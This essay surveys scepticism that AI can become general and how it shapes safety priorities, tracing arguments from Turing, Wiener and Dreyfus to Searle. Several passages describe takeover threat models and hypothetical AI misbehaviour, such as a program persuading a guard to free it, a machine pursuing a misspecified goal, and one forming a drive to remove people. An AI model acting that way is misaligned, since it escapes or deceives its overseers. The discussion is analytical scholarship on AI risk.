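# How beliefs that AI cannot become general shape researchers' safety priorities

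## What it means to say that AI cannot become general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is a machine that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers and philosophers have argued since 1950 over whether such a machine is possible. Capability sceptics range from those who think no computer will ever do this to those who think only that it is a long way off.

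Doubt that AI can become general matters to AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, because only some harms would require a very capable machine. The gravest harm is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Present harms are far less dramatic and come from systems already in use, through biased decisions, fraud or misplaced trust. Someone who expects no general AI has a reason to worry less about extinction, but the strength of that reason depends on exactly what the person denies.

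Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call the question of whether AGI will transform society "analytically prior" to whether it will help or harm, and complain that people skip the first question. Their example is the UN secretary-general's response to the 2023 statement in which prominent AI researchers warned of extinction. He treated the statement as the shared view of experts, although experts disagreed about whether a transformative AGI was coming at all.

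### Which machine the sceptic denies

AGI has no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) collects a sample of definitions. In 1997 Mark Gubrud defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits.

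*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence, including OpenAI's. (Language models drafted most of that text and the researchers checked it.) Some definitions set a level of performance, such as doing most professions as well as a typical human, beating the best experts at nearly every cognitive task, or matching a well-educated adult across the abilities that psychologists measure. Others specify a particular ability, such as pursuing goals without instructions about the method, automating AI research, or automating science as a whole. "Transformative AI" is defined by effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution rather than by abilities. Forecasts vary greatly with the definition used. In one survey of AI researchers,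 two descriptions of the target produced median dates 69 years apart.

A few groups have tried to turn the idea into a scale. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the well-educated adult as their standard, split general intelligence into ten domains and adapted human psychological tests to each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. Google DeepMind's scale keeps depth of performance apart from breadth. It put the leading language models on its first rung, "Emerging AGI", and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that most older ideas of AGI correspond to a higher rung, "Competent AGI". (A language model is a system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and act through software tools.)

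Because people use so many different standards for AGI, they can look at the same machine and disagree completely about whether it qualifies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions commentators who deny that AGI will ever come, as well as Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who suggested that some models on sale had already reached a kind of AGI. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4 in 2023, people argued over whether the model's performance counted as AGI, but hardly anyone disputed the performance itself.

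Some critics go further and call AGI incoherent as a threshold, because a system can write expert code and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues answer that "every task at expert level" is a clear target even when a system's abilities are uneven. Unevenness does make progress hard to judge, because a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields may be close to that target or far from it, depending on which fields remain.

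### Never, not by this method, not soon

An in-principle sceptic holds that no computer could ever have general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) take this position in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, stating outright that AGI is impossible rather than distant or difficult.

A method sceptic claims only that current methods will not produce general AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is one. Axios reported in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* that in December 2025 he called language models useful but said they would probably never deliver the promised revolution, whereas AGI could. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun is another. Sarma and colleagues report his view that language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan, and that a different design could supply these.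 A method sceptic need not think general AI is far away. In 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer.

A timeline sceptic accepts that general AI is possible but thinks it is far off. The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* calls such people "when-skeptics" and says they typically expect chips to stop improving, training data to run out or costs to soar.

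The three claims differ in how easily they can be tested. Anyone can check a timeline claim by waiting, if it gives a date. A method claim is wrong if the method produces general AI, but laboratories keep adding to their methods, so people can dispute whether the successful method is still the original one. The in-principle claim is the hardest to test, because anyone who holds it can deny that an impressive machine is really general. It is also hard to support with evidence. Landgrebe and Smith review audits showing that popular AI tests had leaked into training data, but concede that bad tests do not prove their thesis.

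The different meanings of this claim also lead to different advice. If general AI is impossible, it is never worth preparing for. If only current methods cannot produce it, someone should watch for new methods that might. If it is possible but far off, when to start preparing depends on how long the preparations would take.

### Philosophical, mathematical and engineering grounds

The philosophical grounds for saying that AI cannot become general concern what intelligence is. Fisher and Severini attribute to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn the view that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution, so a computer cannot have it. Even if that is right, a machine without "real" intelligence might still plan, persuade and write software as well as any person, and most safety questions depend on those abilities.

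The mathematical arguments that AI cannot become general concern what anyone can compute or model. Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a behaviour only if we can obtain an adequate model of it. They add that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, and that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history does not match the average over all possible histories.

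Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to illustrate a non-ergodic process. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, but a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Machine learning depends on future cases coming from the same distribution as the training cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodic processes do not meet this condition, so a good score on past data does not guarantee good performance on future cases.

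The argument looks weakest where it moves from "no guarantee" to "never". A model can cope with new conditions even if no theorem guarantees that it will. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are computable partial models of a complex system, good enough for mostly correct syntax, but they rule out a model of the whole system. They may be right, but that would be little comfort, because a harmful machine might need to model only some parts of the system.

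Engineering grounds concern what builders can do with the means they have. They include LeCun's list of missing capacities and the estimate, cited by Sarma and colleagues, that language models will use up the stock of good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. Such grounds can support the claim that AI will not become general soon or by current methods, but not the claim that it never will, because later engineers may find a way around these limits.

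Arguments from the general shape of technological growth have a similar limitation. Fisher and Severini describe the work of Theodore Modis, who holds that growth curves eventually flatten. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but adoption in the United States has since passed 90%. The curve did flatten in the end, as any percentage must, but it was hard to predict at what level.

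### From a belief about machines to a judgement of risk

Take a harm that only general AI could cause. Its probability is a product:

*chance of the harm = chance that general AI arrives × chance of the harm if it does*

Both factors apply to a particular period. A timeline sceptic may think arrival very unlikely by 2040 but very likely by 2200, and so be calm about one century but alarmed about the next. Within a given period, halving the chance of arrival also halves the risk.

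Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a longer chain of claims of the same kind. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and understand their strategic situation. Later claims include that there will be strong incentives to deploy these systems and, finally, that humanity will permanently lose power. Each claim is conditional on the ones before it. A capability sceptic disputes the first claim, which makes all the later ones matter less.

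Most harms from AI are not like this, because they can also happen without general AI. For these there is a second term:

*chance of the harm = (chance that general AI arrives × chance of the harm if it does) + (chance that it does not × chance of the harm if it does not)*

Someone who is certain that general AI will never come can rule out harm from it. The full chance of harm from AI that isn't general remains, and no argument about the limits of computers has reduced it.

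| Type of risk | What goes wrong | Does it need general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an autonomous system | A system escapes human control and takes power | It needs great capability in several fields, perhaps short of full generality |
| Deliberate misuse | Criminals, terrorists or states use AI to do damage | No |
| Accidents from unreliable systems | A system with real responsibilities makes mistakes | No |
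| Misplaced trust | People rely on output that does not deserve it | No |
| Concentration of power | A few firms or governments control the technology and gain from it | No |
| Surveillance | Someone uses AI to watch people on a large scale | No |

The takeover row is hedged because takeover may require less capability than people assume, so the risk may not be zero even if full generality is impossible. Carlsmith's criterion is systems that beat the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, likewise hold that a variety of advanced capabilities could be enough for an existential risk. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and persuasion may come before AGI on any definition. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic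 and Google DeepMind tie their extra precautions to particular dangerous abilities for this reason.

A "No" entry means that the harm can occur without general AI, but general AI might still make it far worse. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who intends it: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Only one of these five pathways depends on an AI that means to kill. The capability the others would require varies by scenario, so a sceptic of general AI may reasonably discount the most extreme kinds of misuse while still giving full weight to the everyday ones.

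### Four conclusions that sceptics have drawn

Some who believe that AI cannot become general conclude that there is little to fear from a machine takeover. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith defend a book subtitled *AI without fear* and treat talk of machines destroying mankind as hyperbole. But they also complain of high error rates in AI-written software and of outages that follow when companies use it.

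Others worry about the harm that unintelligent AI could do. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), Marcus coined the term "Mediocre AI" for systems that are unreliable but widely deployed. He argues that access makes them dangerous, since even a fool could destroy the world with the nuclear codes. Companies were already raising money to connect error-prone language models to every kind of software.

That view can easily lead to fear of the people who use AI, and Marcus holds both views. He cites a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that language models let criminals write more convincing phishing messages, faster and in greater numbers. He also describes how terrorism and mass propaganda could lead to nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic. So someone who doubts that current methods can produce general AI can still fear catastrophe, and Marcus put the chance of it above zero.

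The fourth conclusion is that hype about AGI is dangerous. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI attracts investment, makes the path chosen by large companies look inevitable and gives governments an excuse to neglect what existing systems do to people. It makes the same criticism of people who warn of extinction, because they too describe the technology as all-powerful. This argument is mainly about who gains from the belief that AGI is coming, and it could hold even if that belief were true.

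None of the four follows from doubt about general AI alone. Each also needs a premise about the world: that people will check the machines' work, that they won't, that criminals will find the tools useful, or that talk of the future crowds out attention to the present. Two sceptics who agree on everything about computers can therefore have opposite safety priorities, meaning the risks they would put first for money, research or regulation.

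### Doubting general AI and doubting the risk

Denying that AI will become general is different from denying that it is dangerous, and people hold every combination of the two views. Marcus doubts that language models lead to AGI but is still alarmed about AI. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes people who expect machines far more intelligent than humans but think these machines could not take over, or would not want to.

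The literature often conflates the two. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has published two surveys of what he calls AI risk scepticism, and both argue against the sceptics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares them to people who deny climate change and closes with ways to win them over. About half a dozen of the three dozen or so objections it lists are doubts about capability, such as "Too Far" and "Superintelligence is Impossible". Others are quite different, for instance that we could always switch the machine off. Yampolskiy notes the difference at one point, writing that people who think superintelligence is impossible will usually agree that it could do harm if it existed. In terms of the product above, they dispute only the chance of arrival.

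He replies to them that even a tiny probability outweighs their doubt when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. But with an infinite stake, the same argument works for any danger of a similar size at any probability above zero, so researchers cannot use it to choose which danger to work on. He gives the timeline sceptics a better answer, which is that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the machines.

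Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort the objections by the kind of mistake they see in each. They state a general rule: "Skepticism of possibilities is also skepticism of related risks." The word "related" limits the rule, because doubt about superintelligence is doubt about the risks of superintelligence and implies nothing about surveillance, biased algorithms or lost privacy. Yet the survey also covers people who want those problems dealt with first, under the heading "Something Else Takes Priority", so a researcher who spends a career on the harms of facial recognition can be classed among those who doubt the risks of AI.

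## 1950 to 1979: the first warnings and the first denials

People have long argued that machines are nothing to fear because there are things they cannot do. In the early days, some also reasoned in the other direction, from whether machines were to be feared to what they could do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. He then answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

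In 1950, Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines, which held that they would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot exist. In this objection, fear produces the belief about capability. Turing suspected that it was common among intellectuals, who prize thinking more than other people do. He didn't think it worth refuting, and suggested that its holders needed consolation instead, perhaps from the transmigration of souls. His dismissal was logically fair, since a dreadful outcome can still be likely. But it didn't address the fear itself, and in a talk in Manchester about a year later, Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

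The objection that mattered most for safety came from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing replied that if this means a machine never does anything really new, the same may be true of people, whose original work may have grown out of what they were taught. He rejected the claim that machines can never surprise us, because they often surprised him. He thought people who believed it wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, and remarked that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

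Two more of the nine objections stayed in use for a long time. One starts from Gödel's theorem, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas used in 1961 to argue that minds cannot be explained as machines. The other, called the argument from informality of behaviour, is that people cannot be machines because no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing answered that this confuses rules of conduct, which people knowingly follow, with laws of behaviour, which describe what their bodies do whether they know it or not, and that people may obey such laws even if they have no complete set of rules.

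### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Ten years later Lovelace's objection became an argument about safety. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that the public thought a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. People concluded that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, so they "pooh-poohed" the dangers.

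Wiener's evidence against them was programs that played checkers (draughts). A simple program scores each possible move by adding weighted points for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would best have matched the games won rather than those lost, and plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer, using tactics and weights the programmer had not foreseen.

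Wiener warned that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it did only after it has finished, when their criticism is no longer much use, and that people may give it a purpose that only roughly matches what they want. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a graver example, a learning machine decides when to launch nuclear missiles. Because nobody has enough experience of nuclear war to train it on, it has to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the nation does not survive.

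An off switch would not solve this, because people also have to realize in time that they should use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position.

Wiener's warnings did not depend on machines becoming as intelligent as people. He thought the brain would remain better at some level for a long time. When an interviewer asked him in 1964 whether machines might come to learn more than people, he said "certainly not for a long time, if ever", according to U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* By the standards of the later debate, he was a timeline sceptic.

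Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September under the title "A Refutation". He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Apart from the occasional malfunction, in his view, it returns only what somebody put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion too.

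Samuel's inference runs roughly like this:

1. Everything a machine does follows from instructions that people gave it.
2. So the machine has no will of its own.
3. So it cannot turn against people.
4. So the danger Wiener described does not exist.

Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the last, because the danger Wiener described does not require a machine to have a will. His bottle factory has no will, and it bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do.

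The phrase "put in" is the problem, because a program's output may depend entirely on what the programmer put in without the programmer having intended or foreseen it. Samuel's own program is a very good example. He put in a procedure for adjusting weights, and the program used it to develop play that beat him. In one sense he had put that play in himself, but he had not foreseen it.

Samuel's objection did have some basis, because Wiener sometimes wrote as if machines had wills. In a 1949 passage that Vice has quoted, Wiener compared machines to a genie that would not willingly go back in the bottle and might not be well disposed to us. His 1960 article compares intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who came to dominate his less intelligent Roman master. Samuel's reply is a good objection to these two comparisons, but it does not apply to Wiener's example of the bottle factory, where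 the machine causes harm by following its instructions.

By 1964 the two men were closer than their quarrel suggests, since both held people responsible for any harm that came from machines. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that if people left everything to machines and came to harm, it would be suicide, not assassination. A machine may give you what you ask for, he said, but "it won't tell you what to ask for". The two men still disagreed about whether people would understand their machines well enough to stay in charge.

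Samuel thought people would keep control of intelligent machines, and the journalist Gilbert Burck (1964) set out his reasons for the readers of *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?*. Samuel believed that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the machine itself will have. People would therefore have to improve their own understanding before they could improve machines, and that understanding would give them control. This is a much better argument than the one about the will, because it addresses Wiener's actual worry. It is also an empirical claim, and programs that improve with practice count against it, because people can use them to produce a skill they don't understand.

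Samuel admitted one exception, an artificial brain as complex as the human one, which might act independently. He thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck added that such a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents for each of 10 billion cells and 1 cent for each connection. But at those prices, with the article's average of 100 connections per cell, the total is about $10.5 billion, so Burck's estimate was roughly a hundred million times too high.

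Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described a 1952 essay by Wiener, who was then still calm about computers, as level-headed. He wrote that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, with fears that turned out "largely unjustified". Samuel also faulted the essay for underrating computers and mistaking the difficult for the impossible. So over the years he had raised his estimate of what machines could do without raising his estimate of the risk. Two decades without a disaster gave his view only limited support, because Wiener's gravest warning had not been tested. As far as anyone knows, no government had let a learning machine decide when to launch its missiles.

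Mortimer Taube, a specialist in library indexing, took a harder line in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). He argued that computers only manipulate formal symbols, whereas translating and understanding are not formal processes. He thought researchers were announcing machines that nobody had shown to be possible, and he objected to the bad science and the claims people built on it. Whether a checkers program "really" learns mattered to Taube, but Wiener's argument depended only on the program's play changing in ways its author could not follow.

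### Dreyfus on rules and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the fullest case that AI could not become general. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for RAND, began with unfulfilled predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded quickly on easy tasks and then stagnated. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and had mostly learned how hard it was.

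Dreyfus blamed what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, separate, definite steps like those of a digital computer. Simon and Allen Newell had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver program with the spoken reasoning of a person working on the same logic problem, and reported that they matched, with five exceptions. In one exception, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program could not do. Dreyfus took the exceptions as signs of a different kind of thinking. He also considered the argument that a digital computer can simulate any physical process, including the brain. He accepted this in principle, but said that in practice nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He also replied that simulating the brain's chemistry would not show that people think in discrete steps.

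In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus disputed four assumptions behind AI research: that the brain works by on-off switching, that the mind applies rules to bits of information, that people can express all knowledge in formal rules, and that the world consists of independent facts.

Dreyfus's case centred on relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past races, he wrote, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine that checks every such possibility will never finish, and if it skips some, it will sometimes miss the one that matters. A person can keep these possibilities at the edge of awareness without going through them one by one.

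Language raises the same problem. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation: "The box was in the pen." In a story about a child looking for his toy box, every reader knows the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought no program could store and search all the facts of this kind that people know. Dreyfus added that rules would not help even if the facts were few. "Stand near me" can mean pressing up close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. To determine the meaning of one word by rule, a program must first interpret the context, which consists of other words that need interpreting in turn.

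He described skill in much the same way. A chess player thinking aloud for Simon's research said that he noticed an undefended rook. Something about the whole board drew his eye there without his examining every piece, and he started to count out moves only after that.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a furious rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that Dreyfus was holding machines to a superhuman standard, since people at the races also overlook things like a jockey's quarrel. He also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the weak machines of their first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

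Papert's second point has held up. Language models now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily, and they run on digital computers. They learned from text instead of following handwritten rules. Dreyfus was therefore right about handwritten rules but wrong about computers, much as Turing's distinction between rules and laws would suggest. Dreyfus had considered learning but dismissed it because he thought that learning a language already requires the human abilities in question.

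In the terms of the later debate, he was a method sceptic, though the method he doubted was the digital computer itself. He thought an entirely different kind of machine might succeed.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. He also reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw's program in 35 moves in October 1960. Both statements are about the past, and neither was outlandish. Burck had told *Fortune* readers in 1964 that no program played much better than an advanced novice.

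Then Richard Greenblatt of MIT wrote the chess program Mac Hack, and Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves in 1967, according to the game record in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his line about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur in his book.

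Later accounts make Dreyfus sound much rasher by attributing to him two claims about chess that his 1965 paper does not make. *MacHack Attack*, a history of the MacHack chess program, says he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, says he believed that a computer could not beat a human, even a child.

Dreyfus did make bad predictions about chess, however. He put the game among the activities in which digital computers could make only limited progress, and suggested that they were near the limit. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He conceded that a computer could in principle calculate chess to the end, but thought the practical obstacle would remain. Papert saw the problem at once. Mac Hack already played creditable tournament chess, so Dreyfus was wrong unless the limit lay beyond that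 level, in which case his warning meant little.

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts.

In 1965, Dreyfus thought the harm in AI research was wasted time and money. He compared researchers to alchemists, who had some early success with quicksilver and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He wanted researchers to find out whether they were in the same position before they spent more, and in the meantime to build systems in which people and computers worked together. He wrote that a chess player who could hand the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. In his 1972 book,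 he also worried that people who took the computer as their model of the mind might come to think like machines, and he considered subintelligent people a more serious risk than superintelligent computers. Wiener's danger played no part in his case, and the missile program would still have been dangerous even if Dreyfus had been right about every limit he described.

### Weizenbaum and the decisions machines should not make

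Some of Dreyfus's contemporaries worried about machine intelligence because it differed from human intelligence. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer, he argued, pursues one narrow goal and does not grow up or have feelings. This does no harm in technical problems, but it matters a great deal in military, moral or social decisions, where a human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing even in circumstances that nobody anticipated.

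David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had raised a related fear in *Science*. A computer's answers look neat and certain, and people who want to escape responsibility may accept them as complete. A program might choose a highway's route from physical measurements without accounting for how ugly the result would be. Burck was not very worried, because he thought a company that surrendered its judgement to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors. Competition may protect a company's shareholders, but it does little for people who come before a court or a welfare office, because they can't go elsewhere.

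Such fears suited the mood of the 1960s. Hong (2004) argues in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that as computers began to do things that had seemed to require intelligence, people looked for the essence of humanity in emotions and feelings instead.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and turned parts of the sentence back into a question or prompt, so a remark about someone's mother might bring an invitation to say more about the family. Although the program understood nothing, his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed that a computer system of this kind could one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

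This appalled Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he asked which tasks people should never give to a computer, even if it can do them, a question Dreyfus had passed over. He granted, at least for the sake of argument, that machine intelligence had no upper limit. But he thought it would still be alien, because a machine does not live a human life. He held that nobody should make a computer a judge or a therapist, because those roles require wisdom and respect for the person in front of them.

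He also objected to applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. His example was speech recognition. The Defense Department was paying for research on it, and he feared it would make it easy for governments to listen in on telephone calls. He shared Wiener's concern about understanding, since large programs written by many people over many years had already become incomprehensible to those who relied on them.

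John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, complained in a review that the moralising in Weizenbaum's book was both vehement and vague. He was right that it was vague, since a hospital could not use the word "wisdom" to work out which decisions to keep for its doctors. If a program turned out to treat patients better than people did, Weizenbaum's rule would also harm those patients. But the rule still applies as machines improve. Arguments that computers are incapable of a task stop applying once computers can do it, as Dreyfus's case against using a computer as a translator did when computers learned to translate.

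These men's views of people explain the differences in their fears better than their expectations of machines do. Samuel trusted programmers to understand what they had built, while Wiener and Weizenbaum did not. Samuel thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might talk over their problems with computers almost as they did with employees, and he saw no threat in it. Wiener expected the brain to keep its lead for a long time, yet he feared a war that nobody wanted. Turing, who expected the most of machines, treated the prospect of machines in control with something close to amusement. Taube and Dreyfus expected the least and worried that researchers were wasting effort on a false idea of the mind. Weizenbaum set aside the question of what machines could do and worried about judges, patients and wiretaps.

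## 1980 to 1999: arguments from understanding, from Gödel's theorem and from unreliable software

Weizenbaum knew that ELIZA understood nothing, because he had written it. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that even a program with flawless answers would understand nothing. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

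### The Chinese room

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although this isn't stated in the story. The program could give the same answer because it had a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

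Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
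4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules the program.
5. The rules improve, and so does his skill at following them, until nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program would have nothing that he lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

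He also answers questions in English, and to the people outside, both sets of answers look equally good. But in Searle's view, he knows what only the English words mean. A program works only with the form of symbols (their syntax), and Searle held that form alone can't produce meaning (semantics).

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics said that the man would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbol follows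 which.

The systems reply is better than Searle allowed. His response assumes that if part of a man understood Chinese, the man himself would too. But a laptop can simulate an older computer, which may open files that no other program on the laptop can read. Similarly, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the process he is carrying out amounts to understanding it. Still, Searle was right that his critics' only evidence for understanding was the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough was what they disagreed about.

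Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed back would move the limbs, but he wouldn't know that. He also thought it wouldn't help to simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, since a man could do the same with water pipes and valves, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

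Searle thought that brains were machines that could think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too, perhaps even if its chemistry were different. Fisher and Severini attribute a stronger claim to him, that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution. He isn't clearly a capability sceptic, because his thought experiment assumes from the start that the computer performs perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives two conclusions, neither of which limits what a computer can do. The narrow one is that a program may make a computer appear to understand language without really understanding it, and the broader one is that human minds are not computer-like systems.

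### From no desires to no danger

In October 2014 Searle applied his view to a question of safety. He reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, for The New York Review of Books. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Computers are not conscious.
2. Without consciousness there are no real beliefs, desires or motives.
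3. So a computer cannot really have a malicious motive.
4. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will rise up and kill us all by themselves.

Searle anticipated the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough. In a passage that a reader posted in the forum thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), he conceded that it is enough for many purposes, because nobody cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious. But he thought that fearing a maliciously motivated machine makes sense only if the malice is real.

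Arthur Samuel had made the same inference in 1960, that a machine without a will poses no danger. This is even harder to defend for someone who accepts the Chinese room argument. Suppose the room's rules reproduce the answers of a persuasive Chinese speaker who wants to get out. The notes that come out may well persuade a guard to open the door, even though the man inside has no idea that he is asking for anything. His ignorance would not protect anyone if the danger came from what the notes could get people to do.

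The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, makes the point with a chess program that, like Samuel's checkers program, adjusts its own evaluation of positions with practice. It may come to rate doubled rooks on the c-file highly, although no programmer told it to, and will then tend to put them there. If Searle insists that this isn't a real desire, Häggström is willing to call it a "z-desire" (z for zombie), but the rooks end up on the c-file either way. He sees no reason why a much more capable program couldn't form a z-desire to get rid of people in its way.

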